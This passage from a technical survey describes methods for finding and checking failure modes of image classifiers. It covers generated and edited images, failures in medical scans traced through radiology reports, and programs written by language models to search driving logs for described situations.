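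The actual problem was that Stable Diffusion drew almost only empty plates, with or without grass, while most plates in ImageNet have food on them. Searching the web can introduce the same fault, since Bing's results for plates with utensils also mostly showed empty plates.

Vendrow and colleagues dealt with this by using Textual Inversion to teach the generator a new word for each class. They kept the generator fixed and adjusted only the new word's vector, until prompts containing the word reproduced the class's training images as closely as possible. They could then combine the new word for plates with "in the grass" and get plates like those in ImageNet.

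With these pictures, accuracy fell from 90% to 75% when the plates were on grass. When the team asked for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, to confirm that emptiness was the cause. Grass does lower accuracy somewhat, but an auditor who relied on the first result would have collected pictures of plates on grass to fix a problem caused mainly by empty plates.

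The method needs training images for every class, which someone auditing a commercial service usually doesn't have. It can also reproduce patterns from a dataset, so that generated plates have food on them unless the prompt specifies otherwise.

### Changing one property of a photograph

Editing a real photograph keeps the original object, so it gives stronger evidence of what caused an error than comparing separate photographs does. Photographs of dogs on beaches and dogs in gardens differ in breed, pose and light as well as background. If an editor changes only the garden to a beach and the classifier's answer changes, the background is responsible, at least for that photograph. If the same edit causes errors in many photographs, the auditor has evidence of a failure mode.

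*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) automates this comparison. A captioning model describes a photograph, and a small language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the type of image (such as photograph or painting). A filter rejects changes to the words that name the correct class. The program then finds the noise from which the diffusion model would reproduce the original photograph, and generates a new image from that noise and the edited caption. To preserve the layout, some of the generation steps reuse the model's record of how parts of the original picture relate to one another.

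LANCE checks each edit with CLIP. If x and x′ are the photographs before and after the edit, c and c′ their captions, and I and T the image and text encoders, it measures how well the two changes agree by their cosine similarity:

cos(I(x′) − I(x), T(c′) − T(c))

The score is high when, for example, the picture and the words both move from "garden" towards "beach".

The test covered 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise by their surroundings. As a control, the team also ran the photographs through the generator without changing the captions. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the classifiers.

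| Classifier | Original photographs | Reconstructed, no edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 |

The reconstructions barely affected accuracy, so passing a photograph through the generator was not enough to cause the drop. The edits also revealed specific weaknesses. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers, presumably because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training images.

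### When the edit changes something else

The inference fails if the edit also changes the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. In a picture labelled "space bar", one LANCE edit replaced the typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar. Fifteen people reviewed a sample of 50 edited pictures and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them.

The remaining 5% matter because the measured drops are only four to six points. If ConvNeXt were marked wrong on every picture whose label no longer applied, those pictures alone would lower its score by about 4.3 points, enough to explain its whole drop. For ResNet-50, they would explain up to 4.0 of the 5.8 points. This is a worst case based on a small sample, but it makes the average drops weak evidence of a fault in the classifiers. Changes to the background and the type of image affected the classifiers most,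 and the reviewers also rated the labels least reliable for these two kinds of edit.

Some edits keep the label but change too much. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the editor also altered the person's apparent gender and made the person muscular. If a classifier then gave a different answer, any of these changes might have been the cause.

Later image editors restrict where a change can occur. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an object's outline to confine an edit to that object and to restore the pixels outside it. The paper tests segmentation models, which can react to small changes anywhere in a picture. For one model, Mask2Former, the overlap between predicted and true outlines was 88.1% on the original images and 87.5% on reconstructions. It was 85.4% when the editor changed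 an object's colour and 61.5% when it changed the material, for example to wood or stone. The editor itself accounts for only a small part of the drop for material changes, but an auditor must still decide whether a wooden or stone version of the object is a fair test.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits images with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, and accepts an edit only if the picture changes enough inside the intended region and very little outside it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) runs Qwen-Image-Edit with an instruction to preserve the content, to see what the editor changes anyway. Both studies audit vision-language models, but their checks would work equally well for an image classifier. The second check can't expose artefacts that appear only when the editor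 draws something new, such as a blurred edge around a new background.

### Filtering out bad pictures

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) points out that testing a classifier on a generated picture reveals little about the classifier if people can't recognise the picture as its supposed class. Wiles and colleagues inspected 2,000 pictures from Imagen and found that 3.95% did not show the requested class. Complex prompts cause more trouble. For example, a request for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

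Vendrow and colleagues use CLIP to remove generated pictures that do not match their descriptions. They keep a picture only if it is similar enough to both a caption that names the object and another that names the changed condition. About 80% of the pictures passed for "in the grass", 48% for "in the rain" and 30% for objects shown with a person. In a study with paid online workers, the workers were more likely to see both the object and the condition in filtered pictures. However, the filter is more likely to keep pictures of objects that CLIP recognises easily, so it may also remove some of the difficult pictures that an auditor wants.

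*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) shows how much a program that searches for the hardest pictures depends on its filter. GPT-6 Luna proposes ten additions to a caption, and SDXL, an image generator from 2023, draws a picture for each expanded caption. An object detector serves as the filter, rejecting pictures in which it can't find the original object. The program then keeps the caption whose picture a ResNet-50 classifier handles worst, and adds to it in the next round.

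Four classifiers averaged 77% accuracy after one round and 24% after three. Pictures made from the class name alone lowered accuracy by no more than one point, so the synthetic style does not explain the drop. But when seven people checked 699 pictures, they disagreed with the detector on 178. The detector had rejected 99 pictures that contained the object and accepted 79 that did not. Its 75% agreement with people is close to 78%, the best figure that *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) cites for earlier automatic checks of a different kind.

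About 16% of the pictures that the detector accepted lacked the object. Choosing the hardest picture probably raises this share, because a classifier will usually do badly when the object isn't there. In the ImageNet run, about six pictures per photograph passed the detector in each round. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the six lacks the object is about 65%.

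Additions can also make a reasonable answer look wrong. Hot-air balloons were among the additions that reduced the classifiers' performance most, but "balloon" is an ImageNet class, so a classifier that answers "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon has correctly named something in the picture. Other additions are unlikely. One caption placed a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup among tiny orbiting planets, yet it passed a filter for implausible text. The filter measures how predictable the words are to a language model, which is only loosely related to whether anyone will ever see the scene.

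### Do the failures occur in real photographs?

The most direct check is to find real photographs that match the description. Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search, and Metzen and colleagues selected 16 photographs from LAION-5B by hand. The table compares the rates of specific confusions, and its last column gives the rate on real photographs found without the added description, where the researchers reported one.

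| Description and wrong answer | Generated | Real | Real, without the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly on a flower, "bee" | 0.72% | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Crayfish in a net, "chain-link fence" | 1.73% | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Flying robin, "hummingbird" | 7.35% | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| Lighthouse on a small island, "submarine" | 12.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Lighter with a flame, "candle" | 41.7% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
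| Orange minivan in snow, "snowplow" (VGG16) | 25% | 8 of 16 | – |
| Orange minivan in snow, "snowplow" (ConvNeXt-B) | 1% | 6 of 16 | – |

The failures in the table also occurred in real photographs, but at very different rates. ConvNeXt-B almost never made the minivan error on generated images, but it made that error on more than a third of the real photographs. The lighter error was more common on generated images than on real photographs.

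The table also leaves out most of the failures. Wiles and colleagues searched for real examples of 36 further failures, using the first 100 results for each description and five classifiers. Only six of the 36 produced the expected confusion at all. In medical imaging, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, 2026) had more success using edited scans to predict changes in real performance.

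Newer generators may not close the gap. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on pictures from generators released between 2022 and 2025. The newer the generator, the worse the classifiers did on real photographs, because the newer generators' pictures were attractive but less varied. The study concerns training, but an equally narrow test set would omit many of the untidy scenes in which classifiers fail. Current generators also leave recognisable traces in their pictures. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), image classifiers learned to tell which of four generators had made a picture. An audited system could respond to these traces too, although the controls described above found little effect on accuracy.

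Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few to reveal the other 30 failures. That may be true of the rare ones, but the classifier gave the label "ping-pong ball" to 75% of the generated white envelopes with a red dot and to none of the photographs. Either the search engine did not return white envelopes with red dots, or the generated envelopes looked unlike real ones. Photographing a real white envelope with a red dot drawn on it could quickly show which.

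## Using clinical reports to find failures in medical imaging

General image-text models are poorly suited to medical scans, partly because text about scans uses a technical vocabulary, as *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* points out. But many scans come with a radiologist's written report. These reports often mention tubes, earlier operations or the patient's position, any of which might affect a classifier. An auditor can take candidate descriptions from the reports, as Domino did for chest X-rays.

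### From report sentences to hypotheses

LADDER, which Ghosh, Syed and colleagues introduce in *ladder*, gives report sentences to a language model and asks what they suggest about a classifier's mistakes. It works in five steps:

1. LADDER learns a linear map π from the classifier's internal vector for an image, Φ(x), to the vector that a medical image-text model gives the same image.
2. For one disease, it averages the mapped vectors of the correctly classified images, subtracts the average for the misclassified ones, and retrieves the 100 report sentences closest to the difference.
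3. GPT-4o reads these sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes properties that the classifier may depend on. It writes five test sentences for each property.
4. LADDER scores each image of the disease against the test sentences. Images with low scores form a suspected slice, which counts as failing if its error rate exceeds the rate for the whole class by at least 10%.
5. It retrains the last layer of the classifier to reduce the dependence.

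The score in the fourth step is a dot product:

s(x) = π(Φ(x)) · t

Here t is the average vector of the five test sentences. A low score suggests that the image lacks the property.

The order of the subtraction in the second step matters. Domino looks for what the errors have in common, which for the missed collapsed lungs in the chest-drain case is the absence of a drain. That absence is hard to find through text, because radiologists have little reason to write that a patient has no drain and image-text models handle the word "without" badly. LADDER looks for what the correct cases have and the errors lack, so it can search for "chest tube" (another name for a drain) and take the images that match it least.

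Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER on three sets of everyday pictures and three of medical images (the NIH chest X-rays and the RSNA and VinDr mammograms). On the medical sets, they report Precision@10 about 50% higher than that of Domino and FACTS. In the test on collapsed lungs, several of the retrieved sentences mentioned tubes, and GPT-4o proposed chest tubes as a cause of the errors. The prompt did not include the word "tube" or the name of the dataset, so GPT-4o had fewer hints than in the tests of GH-ESD.

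LADDER reported that the classifier's accuracy was about 98% for collapsed lungs with a drain and 31% for those without. The 31% is probably too low, because the same kind of classifier detected 60.3% of undrained cases in the repair experiment, which used separate drain labels. One likely reason for the difference is that LADDER scores images using the classifier's own internal vectors. If the test sentences mention both a collapsed lung and a tube, an image can score low because the classifier missed the collapsed lung, which adds an error to the group counted as having no drain. An auditor should therefore measure the gap again on a sample of images with drain labels.

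### Repairing the classifier without new labels

To repair the model, LADDER converts each score into a probability and labels an image as having the property if the probability is above 0.5. For each hypothesis, it uses these labels to build a balanced training set and retrains the model's last layer on it. This produces a separate version of the last layer for each hypothesis, and LADDER processes each new image with the version whose hypothesis fits it best.

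The table gives accuracy on diseased patients who lack the telltale feature, which is a drain in the X-rays and calcifications (small calcium deposits) in the mammograms. The last column gives the AUC over all patients.

| Collection | Before repair | Best other method | LADDER | Overall AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | 60.3% | 71.3% | 76.2% | 0.874, 0.868 |
| RSNA mammograms | 69.8% | 72.3% | 76.4% | 0.865, 0.853 |
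| VinDr mammograms | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% | 0.869, 0.862 |

The accuracy figures cover only patients who have the disease. A classifier could improve them just by labeling more patients as diseased. The AUC would not show the extra false alarms because it does not depend on the classifier's decision threshold. A hospital would also need the false-alarm rate before accepting the repaired version.

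The sentences for the NIH X-rays came from reports in MIMIC-CXR, a separate collection, and those for the mammograms came from templates that an earlier project had written with a radiologist, such as "there is a mass in the right breast". Neither set described the audited images. Borrowed sentences only provide words for the findings they mention. The mammogram templates cover masses, calcifications, breast density and a few other findings, so an auditor could not use them to find that a classifier has trouble with breast implants or a particular scanner.

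Ghosh and colleagues addressed this by also giving GPT-4o the patients' records and the technical data stored with each image. With this information, they found that the RSNA classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10 points between images stored under two conventions about which pixel values represent white. Radiologists do not comment on pixel conventions, so reports alone would not have led to the second finding.

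The team also tried replacing the reports with image descriptions generated by models. On everyday pictures, these worked about as well as captions, but on chest X-rays the real reports worked better.

### How well medical models match words to scans

LADDER and similar methods rely on an image-text model to decide which scans match a sentence. *Feasibility Study of CLIP-Based Key Slice Selection in CT Images* (Yamamoto and Kikuchi, 2025) measured how hard this matching can be. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional images, which radiologists call slices (unrelated to slices of a dataset). The researchers took sentences about abnormalities from the reports of cancer patients at one Japanese hospital, translated them into English, and used each model they tested to select the image that best matched each sentence.

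| Matcher | First choice showed the abnormality |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.5% |
| BiomedCLIP, trained on medical papers | 44.8% |
| BiomedCLIP, trained further on the hospital's scans | 51.7% |
| A second radiologist | 78.2% |

Even the best model was wrong about half the time, and in 36% of cases none of its top five choices was right. The radiologist's score shows that the task is difficult for people too, partly because some abnormalities extend over more cross-sections than the answer key allowed. A radiologist who judged the choices without knowing which model had made them accepted 56.3% of the best model's choices.

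The same model was about 95% accurate at deciding whether a cross-section contained a given organ. Medical matchers may therefore be much better at finding large, familiar structures than at finding disease. An audit compares patients rather than neighbouring images from one patient, so its error rate could differ from this study's. But an auditor who searches for "a small nodule behind the heart" should still expect many wrong matches and have a radiologist check a sample of the results.

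More specialised training also helps with photographs of skin. *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model* (Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2024) introduced MONET, a CLIP-type model trained on 105,550 skin images and their descriptions from medical papers and textbooks. On 21 dermatological terms, such as "erythema" (redness) and "bulla" (a large blister), its average AUC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for CLIP.

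To audit a classifier, the MONET method groups the test images by appearance and compares each low-accuracy group with a similar-looking group that has high accuracy. The terms that differ most between the two groups become hypotheses about why the classifier fails. In 100 tests with a planted weakness, the correct term ranked first 59% of the time with MONET and 27% with CLIP. The scoring was lenient, because a test counted as a success if the correct term ranked first for any of about 20 low-accuracy groups.

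In a more realistic test involving two hospitals, a skin cancer classifier trained on images from Vienna had an AUC of 0.885 on other Vienna images but only 0.707 on images from Barcelona. Several of the groups where it failed were described by terms related to redness. In one of them, the classifier called 55 of 74 malignant growths benign. A check of the data suggested that it failed because the reddest images were mostly benign in the Vienna collection but mostly malignant in the Barcelona one.

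### Comparing images, reports and records

A hospital that buys a classifier usually cannot see its internal vectors, so it cannot use LADDER. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) presents a method that needs only outputs from the classifier. It uses Domino's mixture model, but the vector for each case can combine the image, the radiologist's report and metadata such as the direction of the X-ray. A program turns the metadata into short sentences, and BiomedCLIP then encodes all three.

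Liu and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, which has all three kinds of information, and deliberately trained classifiers with one of three faults:

- **Correlation.** In the training data for a collapsed-lung classifier, tubes and other devices appeared mostly in patients without a collapsed lung.
- **Rarity.** Only 2% of the enlarged hearts in another classifier's training data appeared in side views.
- **Label noise.** A third classifier learned to detect any abnormality, but 30% of the abnormal frontal views had the wrong label.

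The team ran the experiment 100 times for each fault, each time sampling 1,000 training images and 300 test images and training a new classifier. The planted slice made up 20% of each test set. The table shows the average Precision@10, along with a baseline that skips the grouping and reports the share of all errors that had the planted property.

| Information used | Correlation | Rarity | Label noise |
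|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| No grouping | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Reports alone did at least as well as images alone for all three faults, so an auditor can get useful results without processing any images. Using more sources did not reliably help. Combining all three sources was never the best choice, perhaps because the method weights them equally even when one is irrelevant.

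Metadata did best on the rare side views because it records the view directly. An auditor with that record could have compared the error rates for the two views without a grouping algorithm. Metadata also recorded the relevant view in the label-noise test, where the failing cases were frontal views, but its score fell to 0.364 and more than half of those runs produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues explain that the wrong labels also caused errors on normal X-rays, and the groups skewed towards these because they outnumbered the planted cases. Every kind of input did better when the planted slice made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%.

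### Why "portable" meant a frontal view

To name a slice, the method compares the words in the reports and metadata of its cases with those of correctly classified cases of the same class. It uses TF-IDF, a standard measure that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text but rare in the others. The score of a word t is

D(t) = average weight in the failing slice − average weight in the correct cases

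For the first two faults, this produced words that an auditor could use directly, such as "tube", "line" and "lateral" (a side view). For the label noise, the recurring word was "portable", although the planted fault concerned frontal views. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines at the bedside for patients who cannot easily move, and these images are normally frontal. Without grouping, the same analysis produced only the word "normal".

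A radiologist would recognise the connection, but might wrongly conclude from "portable" that the classifier fails on very ill patients or on images from a particular machine. The planted fault also affected frontal X-rays of patients who could stand up in the radiology department. An auditor who took the word literally and collected more bedside X-rays would therefore fix only part of the problem. Comparing bedside and standing frontal views would show that both groups were affected.

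### Failures that reports do not mention

Radiologists write reports to help with a patient's care, so they may leave out objects that have no medical importance. The cables of a heart monitor (ECG) are a likely example. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that detects atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in chest X-rays. They grouped the X-rays by the classifier's internal vectors, without using any text, then looked at the groups with the best and worst results and noticed that they differed in how many images showed these cables.

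They then labelled 100 images from each group. The table shows the share with visible cables.

| Patients | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

One would expect this pattern if the classifier treated the cables as a sign of disease. The researchers who labelled the images were not radiologists, but cables are fairly easy to see. They also saved work by labelling only the best and worst groups, since 400 labels were enough to reveal a difference this large.

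The same study helped explain why classifiers detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. In the CheXpert collection, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a chest drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who knew only the patients' sex would have found the gap but might have attributed it to anatomy.

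Some groups remain hard to explain even with detailed records. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, audited a classifier of enlarged hearts on a dataset with more than 80 recorded attributes of the patients and images. Their earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), included tests on X-rays with artificial marks added, so the failing groups were known. In the new study, a simplified version of Domino divided 22,281 test images into 15 groups. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, but only from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and race.

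The comparison makes the discovered groups look more informative than they are. In the group with an accuracy of 0.61, the classifier correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones, so it labeled almost every image positive. The algorithm uses the classifier's predictions to form its groups, and these images mainly shared a positive prediction. Such a group shows that the classifier produces false positives, but not which patients they affect. Without this group, the lowest accuracy is 0.76, not far below the 0.80 for recorded attributes.

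Other groups are harder to explain. Two of them were mostly patients with tubes or other devices, but the classifier found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other, and none of the recorded attributes accounted for the difference. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that specialists examine such groups for an explanation. Olesen and colleagues warn that this may not always work, because a classifier can respond to features that people cannot see.

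### Editing a scan without removing the drain

Image editing can also test a suspected cause of failure in medicine, but editing models often learn the same associations as the classifiers. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (*RadEdit*, 2023) wanted X-rays that showed a chest drain but no collapsed lung, which are rare in real collections. When they used the LANCE approach to remove a collapsed lung from an X-ray, the drain could disappear too, because the model had learned that the two go together.

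RadEdit prevents this with two masks drawn on the image. The text prompt affects only the area inside the "edit" mask, which here covers the collapsed lung. The "keep" mask covers the drain. After each step of the diffusion process, RadEdit restores the original drain:

x ← k · x_original + (1 − k) · x_edited

The value of k is 1 inside the keep mask and 0 elsewhere, and x_original is the original X-ray with noise added to match that step. The rest of the image can change slightly, which prevents a visible seam around the edited area.

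The prompt was "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common phrase for a normal chest X-ray. After filtering, the team had 628 edited images with a drain and no collapsed lung, compared with 16 in the real test set. They also edited X-rays of COVID-19 patients to remove the signs of the disease. In the COVID-19 classifier's training data, the positive and negative images came from different hospitals, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the hospital. For each task, the team compared the biased classifier with a control trained on more suitable data.

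| Task | Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung | Control | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19 | Biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Control | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The controls are important because a poor edit might leave traces of the disease, which would make a positive answer reasonable. They gave the expected answer for most edited images, so poor edits cannot explain the biased classifiers' sharp drop in performance. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the real test sets contain both healthy and diseased patients, while every edited image should receive a negative answer. The 12-point drop for the collapsed-lung control could come from imperfect edits or from some remaining dependence on drains.

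RadEdit needs outlines of both the disease and the object to be preserved. Pérez-García and colleagues tried an automatic method for outlining the collapsed lung, but it often missed part of the lung and included the drain. An auditor must also already suspect that the drain affects the model, since they chose all their tests by hand. LADDER or a review of the reports could raise that suspicion, and RadEdit could then test it.

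### What clinicians need to check

A clinician can often tell whether a classifier fails on a group of images because it relies on a shortcut or because the images are hard for anyone to read. For the collapsed-lung classifier, LADDER's main hypotheses included the presence of chest tubes and the size of the collapse. Relying on tubes is a shortcut, which calls for different training. Small collapses are also harder for radiologists to see, so those failures may require better images or a warning to users.

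In the mammogram results, Ghosh and colleagues treat calcifications as a shortcut, but some calcifications are a sign of breast cancer, so a good classifier should use them. A repair should improve detection in patients without calcifications while still letting the classifier use calcifications in patients who have them. The team expects clinicians to review each suspected bias before any repair, but acknowledges that this review is subjective and needs a more standard procedure.

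Clinicians also need to check the labels. If the labels were taken from the reports, as in the NIH X-rays, a collapsed lung that the radiologist overlooked will be missing from both the report and the label. A classifier that detects it will appear to have raised a false alarm, and an audit based on the same report cannot reveal the radiologist's mistake. Someone has to look at the image again, preferably without seeing the original report.

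### Use on products

In all of these audits, the researchers trained the classifiers themselves, so the results do not show how well the methods work on a product in clinical use. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* places MONET's main uses in "research settings". Seah and colleagues tested a commercial product, but they used labels for drains rather than a search based on written descriptions. Companies may run such searches privately, and Bhatia, who worked on the MIMIC-CXR experiments, founded an auditing firm called Aival.

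Outside auditors have little published information about products to work with. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% reported race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% gave results by age group. A hospital has its own images and reports and can record the product's answers, which are the inputs the method of Liu and colleagues needs. It would also need enough cases of the disease to form stable groups. In their label-noise test, 60 images from the failing slice were too few for metadata alone to produce a valid slice in most runs.

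## Turning descriptions of driving situations into searches and simulations

A scan or photograph shows one moment, but many driving failures depend on what several road users do over a few seconds. An auditor might suspect that a car's planning software, which decides when to steer and brake, reacts late when a pedestrian crosses in front of a turning car. A picture of a person near a car doesn't show whether the car is turning or whether the person is crossing, waiting or walking away. The matcher has to identify what each road user did, which other road users were involved, and the order of events.

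One solution is to search tracks instead of pictures. A track records one object's position, size and direction over time. Driving software calculates tracks from cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A language model translates the auditor's sentence into a short program that searches for tracks matching it.

### The RefAV benchmark

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested this approach on 1,000 recordings, or logs, from Argoverse 2, a public collection of driving data. Each log lasts 15 to 20 seconds and contains video from seven cameras, lidar data, a detailed map and reference tracks that give the position of each labelled object ten times a second.

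The benchmark has 10,000 descriptions, each paired with a log. A method must decide whether the described event happens in the log, give its start and end times, and return the track of every road user that the description refers to. The event never happens in about a fifth of the pairs. One description is "vehicle making left turn through ego-vehicle's path while it is raining". The ego vehicle is the car that made the recording. In one log, the correct answer is the track of a red Mini Cooper while it makes the turn.

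To produce 9,880 of the descriptions, the team first wrote 28 small functions that test for things like turning, accelerating or being in the same lane. A language model combined these functions into programs and described each program in a sentence. Running a program on the reference tracks gave the correct answers for its sentence. People wrote the other 120 descriptions after watching the videos.

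Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2026) report in the final version of their paper that the automatic process had a 70% success rate and that checking the generated programs took 200 hours. For example, the language model's program for "car following a bicyclist" looked for a moving car behind a moving bicycle in the same lane. This also matched cars and bicycles travelling in opposite directions, so the checkers replaced the same-lane test with a test that the car is heading toward the bicycle.

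### From a sentence to a program

RefProg, the team's own search method, gives a language model the description and the list of functions, and asks for a program. For "pedestrian crossing in front of a turning car", a slightly simplified program could look like this:

```
cars = get_objects_of_category("REGULAR_VEHICLE")
people = get_objects_of_category("PEDESTRIAN")
turning_cars = turning(cars)
result = reverse_relationship(being_crossed_by)(turning_cars, people)
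```

The third line keeps each car only for the moments when it is turning. In the last line, `being_crossed_by` draws a line forward from the middle of each turning car, by default up to 10 metres long, and checks whether the centre of a pedestrian crosses it. The crossing counts as continuing until the pedestrian is 5 metres to the side. The function normally returns the cars, so `reverse_relationship` swaps the roles to return the pedestrians.

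Suppose that in one log, car 12 turns left between seconds 6 and 10, and pedestrian 31 walks across its path between seconds 7 and 9. The program returns pedestrian 31 for seconds 7 to 9, with car 12 as the related object. It does not return a pedestrian who crosses in front of a parked car or 12 metres ahead of a turning car. An auditor who thinks a crossing at 12 metres should count can read the program and change its distance limit from 10 metres to 15.

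At this point, the auditor has found a situation but doesn't know whether the system fails in it. Pedestrian 31 may have crossed safely while the audited system did everything right. To test a pedestrian detector, the auditor would run it on the matching seconds of recording and compare the share of pedestrians it misses there with the share it misses elsewhere. Testing planning software requires a simulator, because a recorded pedestrian cannot react if the software brakes earlier or later than the original car did.

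### How well the searches work

The benchmark's main measure is HOTA-Temporal, which combines two scores:

HOTA = average over α of √(DetA · AssA)

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. AssA measures how consistently a method assigns detections of the same object to one identity. The threshold α sets how precisely a position must match, and the measure averages over 19 thresholds. A detection counts as correct only while the described event is happening.

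For example, suppose an event lasts four seconds and every returned position is exact. A method that returns the right pedestrian for only two of the four seconds has a DetA and an AssA of 0.5, so it scores 50%. A method that returns the pedestrian for all four seconds but under two different identities, each for two seconds, has a DetA of 1 and an AssA of 0.5, so it scores 71%.

The table gives HOTA-Temporal in percent for four ways of choosing tracks. The last column uses tracks from Le3DE2E, an automatic tracker.

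| Method | Reference tracks | Automatic tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Return every object | 13.3 | – |
| Return every object of the type named | 21.4 | 19.2 |
| Compare pictures of each object with the description, using CLIP | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| Write a program (RefProg) | 64.8 | 50.1 |

With automatic tracks, CLIP did worse than a method that used only the object type from the description. CLIP received cropped images of one object at a time, so it had no information about movement and little about other road users. Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects named in a text, scored only 4.0. It often drew a box when nothing in the log matched. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to training images that always contained a match.

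Having a VLM describe each object did not solve the problem either. The final version of the paper includes results for ReferGPT, which gives a VLM pictures of each object along with its speed and position as numbers, then compares the VLM's captions with the description being searched for. ReferGPT scored 20.7 with GPT-5-mini, while RefProg scored 42.3 with GPT-5. The team also gave GPT-5 the tracks and the map and let it write its own code without any ready-made functions. This approach scored 37.2, fairly close to RefProg, but cost more than five times as much.

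RefProg has an advantage on this benchmark because nearly all the descriptions came from the same functions it uses. An auditor's own description may need a condition that no function covers. RefProg has no function for weather or lighting, so it cannot check whether it was raining when the Mini Cooper turned. Even with its advantage, RefProg scored only 64.8 with reference tracks, which means many of its errors came from translating the descriptions. Automatic tracking lowered its score by another 15 points.

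### The 2025 and 2026 challenges

Eight teams entered a public competition on the benchmark in 2025, and the best scored 53.4. The top three teams kept the program-writing approach and improved how the language model wrote its code, for example by giving it error messages or having a second model revise the program.

Chen and Greer (2026), in *SMc2f*, added a search of the pictures before the program runs and a check of the tracks afterwards:

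1. CLIP compares the description with three-second stretches of video and keeps the best five stretches of each log.
2. A language model writes the program after seeing the ten most similar examples from a store of programs that gave exactly the right answer on training logs. If the program crashes, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A matcher trained on pairs of descriptions and tracks, much as CLIP is trained on captions and pictures, removes tracks that fit poorly.

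On the benchmark's validation logs, HOTA-Temporal rose from 40.2 for Chen and Greer's own run of RefProg to 48.3 with the first step, 51.3 with the first two and 53.1 with all three. CLIP therefore brought the largest gain, although it had done badly when it had to pick out the right object by itself. Narrowing the search also cut processing time by roughly half. But the first step always keeps five stretches, so it can't show that an event is absent, and the later steps can't recover an event from a stretch that the first step discarded.

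*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the next competition. The table shows the entry's score on the validation logs as the team added each part. HOTA-Track is a variant that gives credit for the right object even when the times are wrong.

| Version of AutoMine | HOTA-Temporal | HOTA-Track |
|---|---|---|
| Program from a single request | 22.1 | 31.1 |
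| With repaired tracks | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| With better functions, including visual ones | 31.5 | 41.9 |
| With revision after trial runs | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| With reworded descriptions | 35.0 | 45.9 |

The better functions made the biggest difference. Some judge movement over several frames instead of one. Others send pictures to a VLM to check things that tracks do not record, such as rain, traffic lights or whether something hides a pedestrian. AutoMine could therefore check both the turn and the rain in the Mini Cooper example.

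To revise a program, AutoMine runs it on some logs and gives the language model a summary of the results, including the types of object and the share of logs with no result. This often reveals that the model swapped two road users or set a limit too strictly. But an empty result can be correct when an event is rare, so an auditor should check that a loosened program still fits the original description.

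AutoMine came third in the 2026 challenge with 36.4, behind entries that scored 38.5 and 37.0. These scores are lower than those of 2025, probably because the later test was harder or scored more strictly. RefProg had earlier scored 50.1, but AutoMine's starting version scored 22.1 with the same tracker and a newer language model, so results from different years are not comparable.

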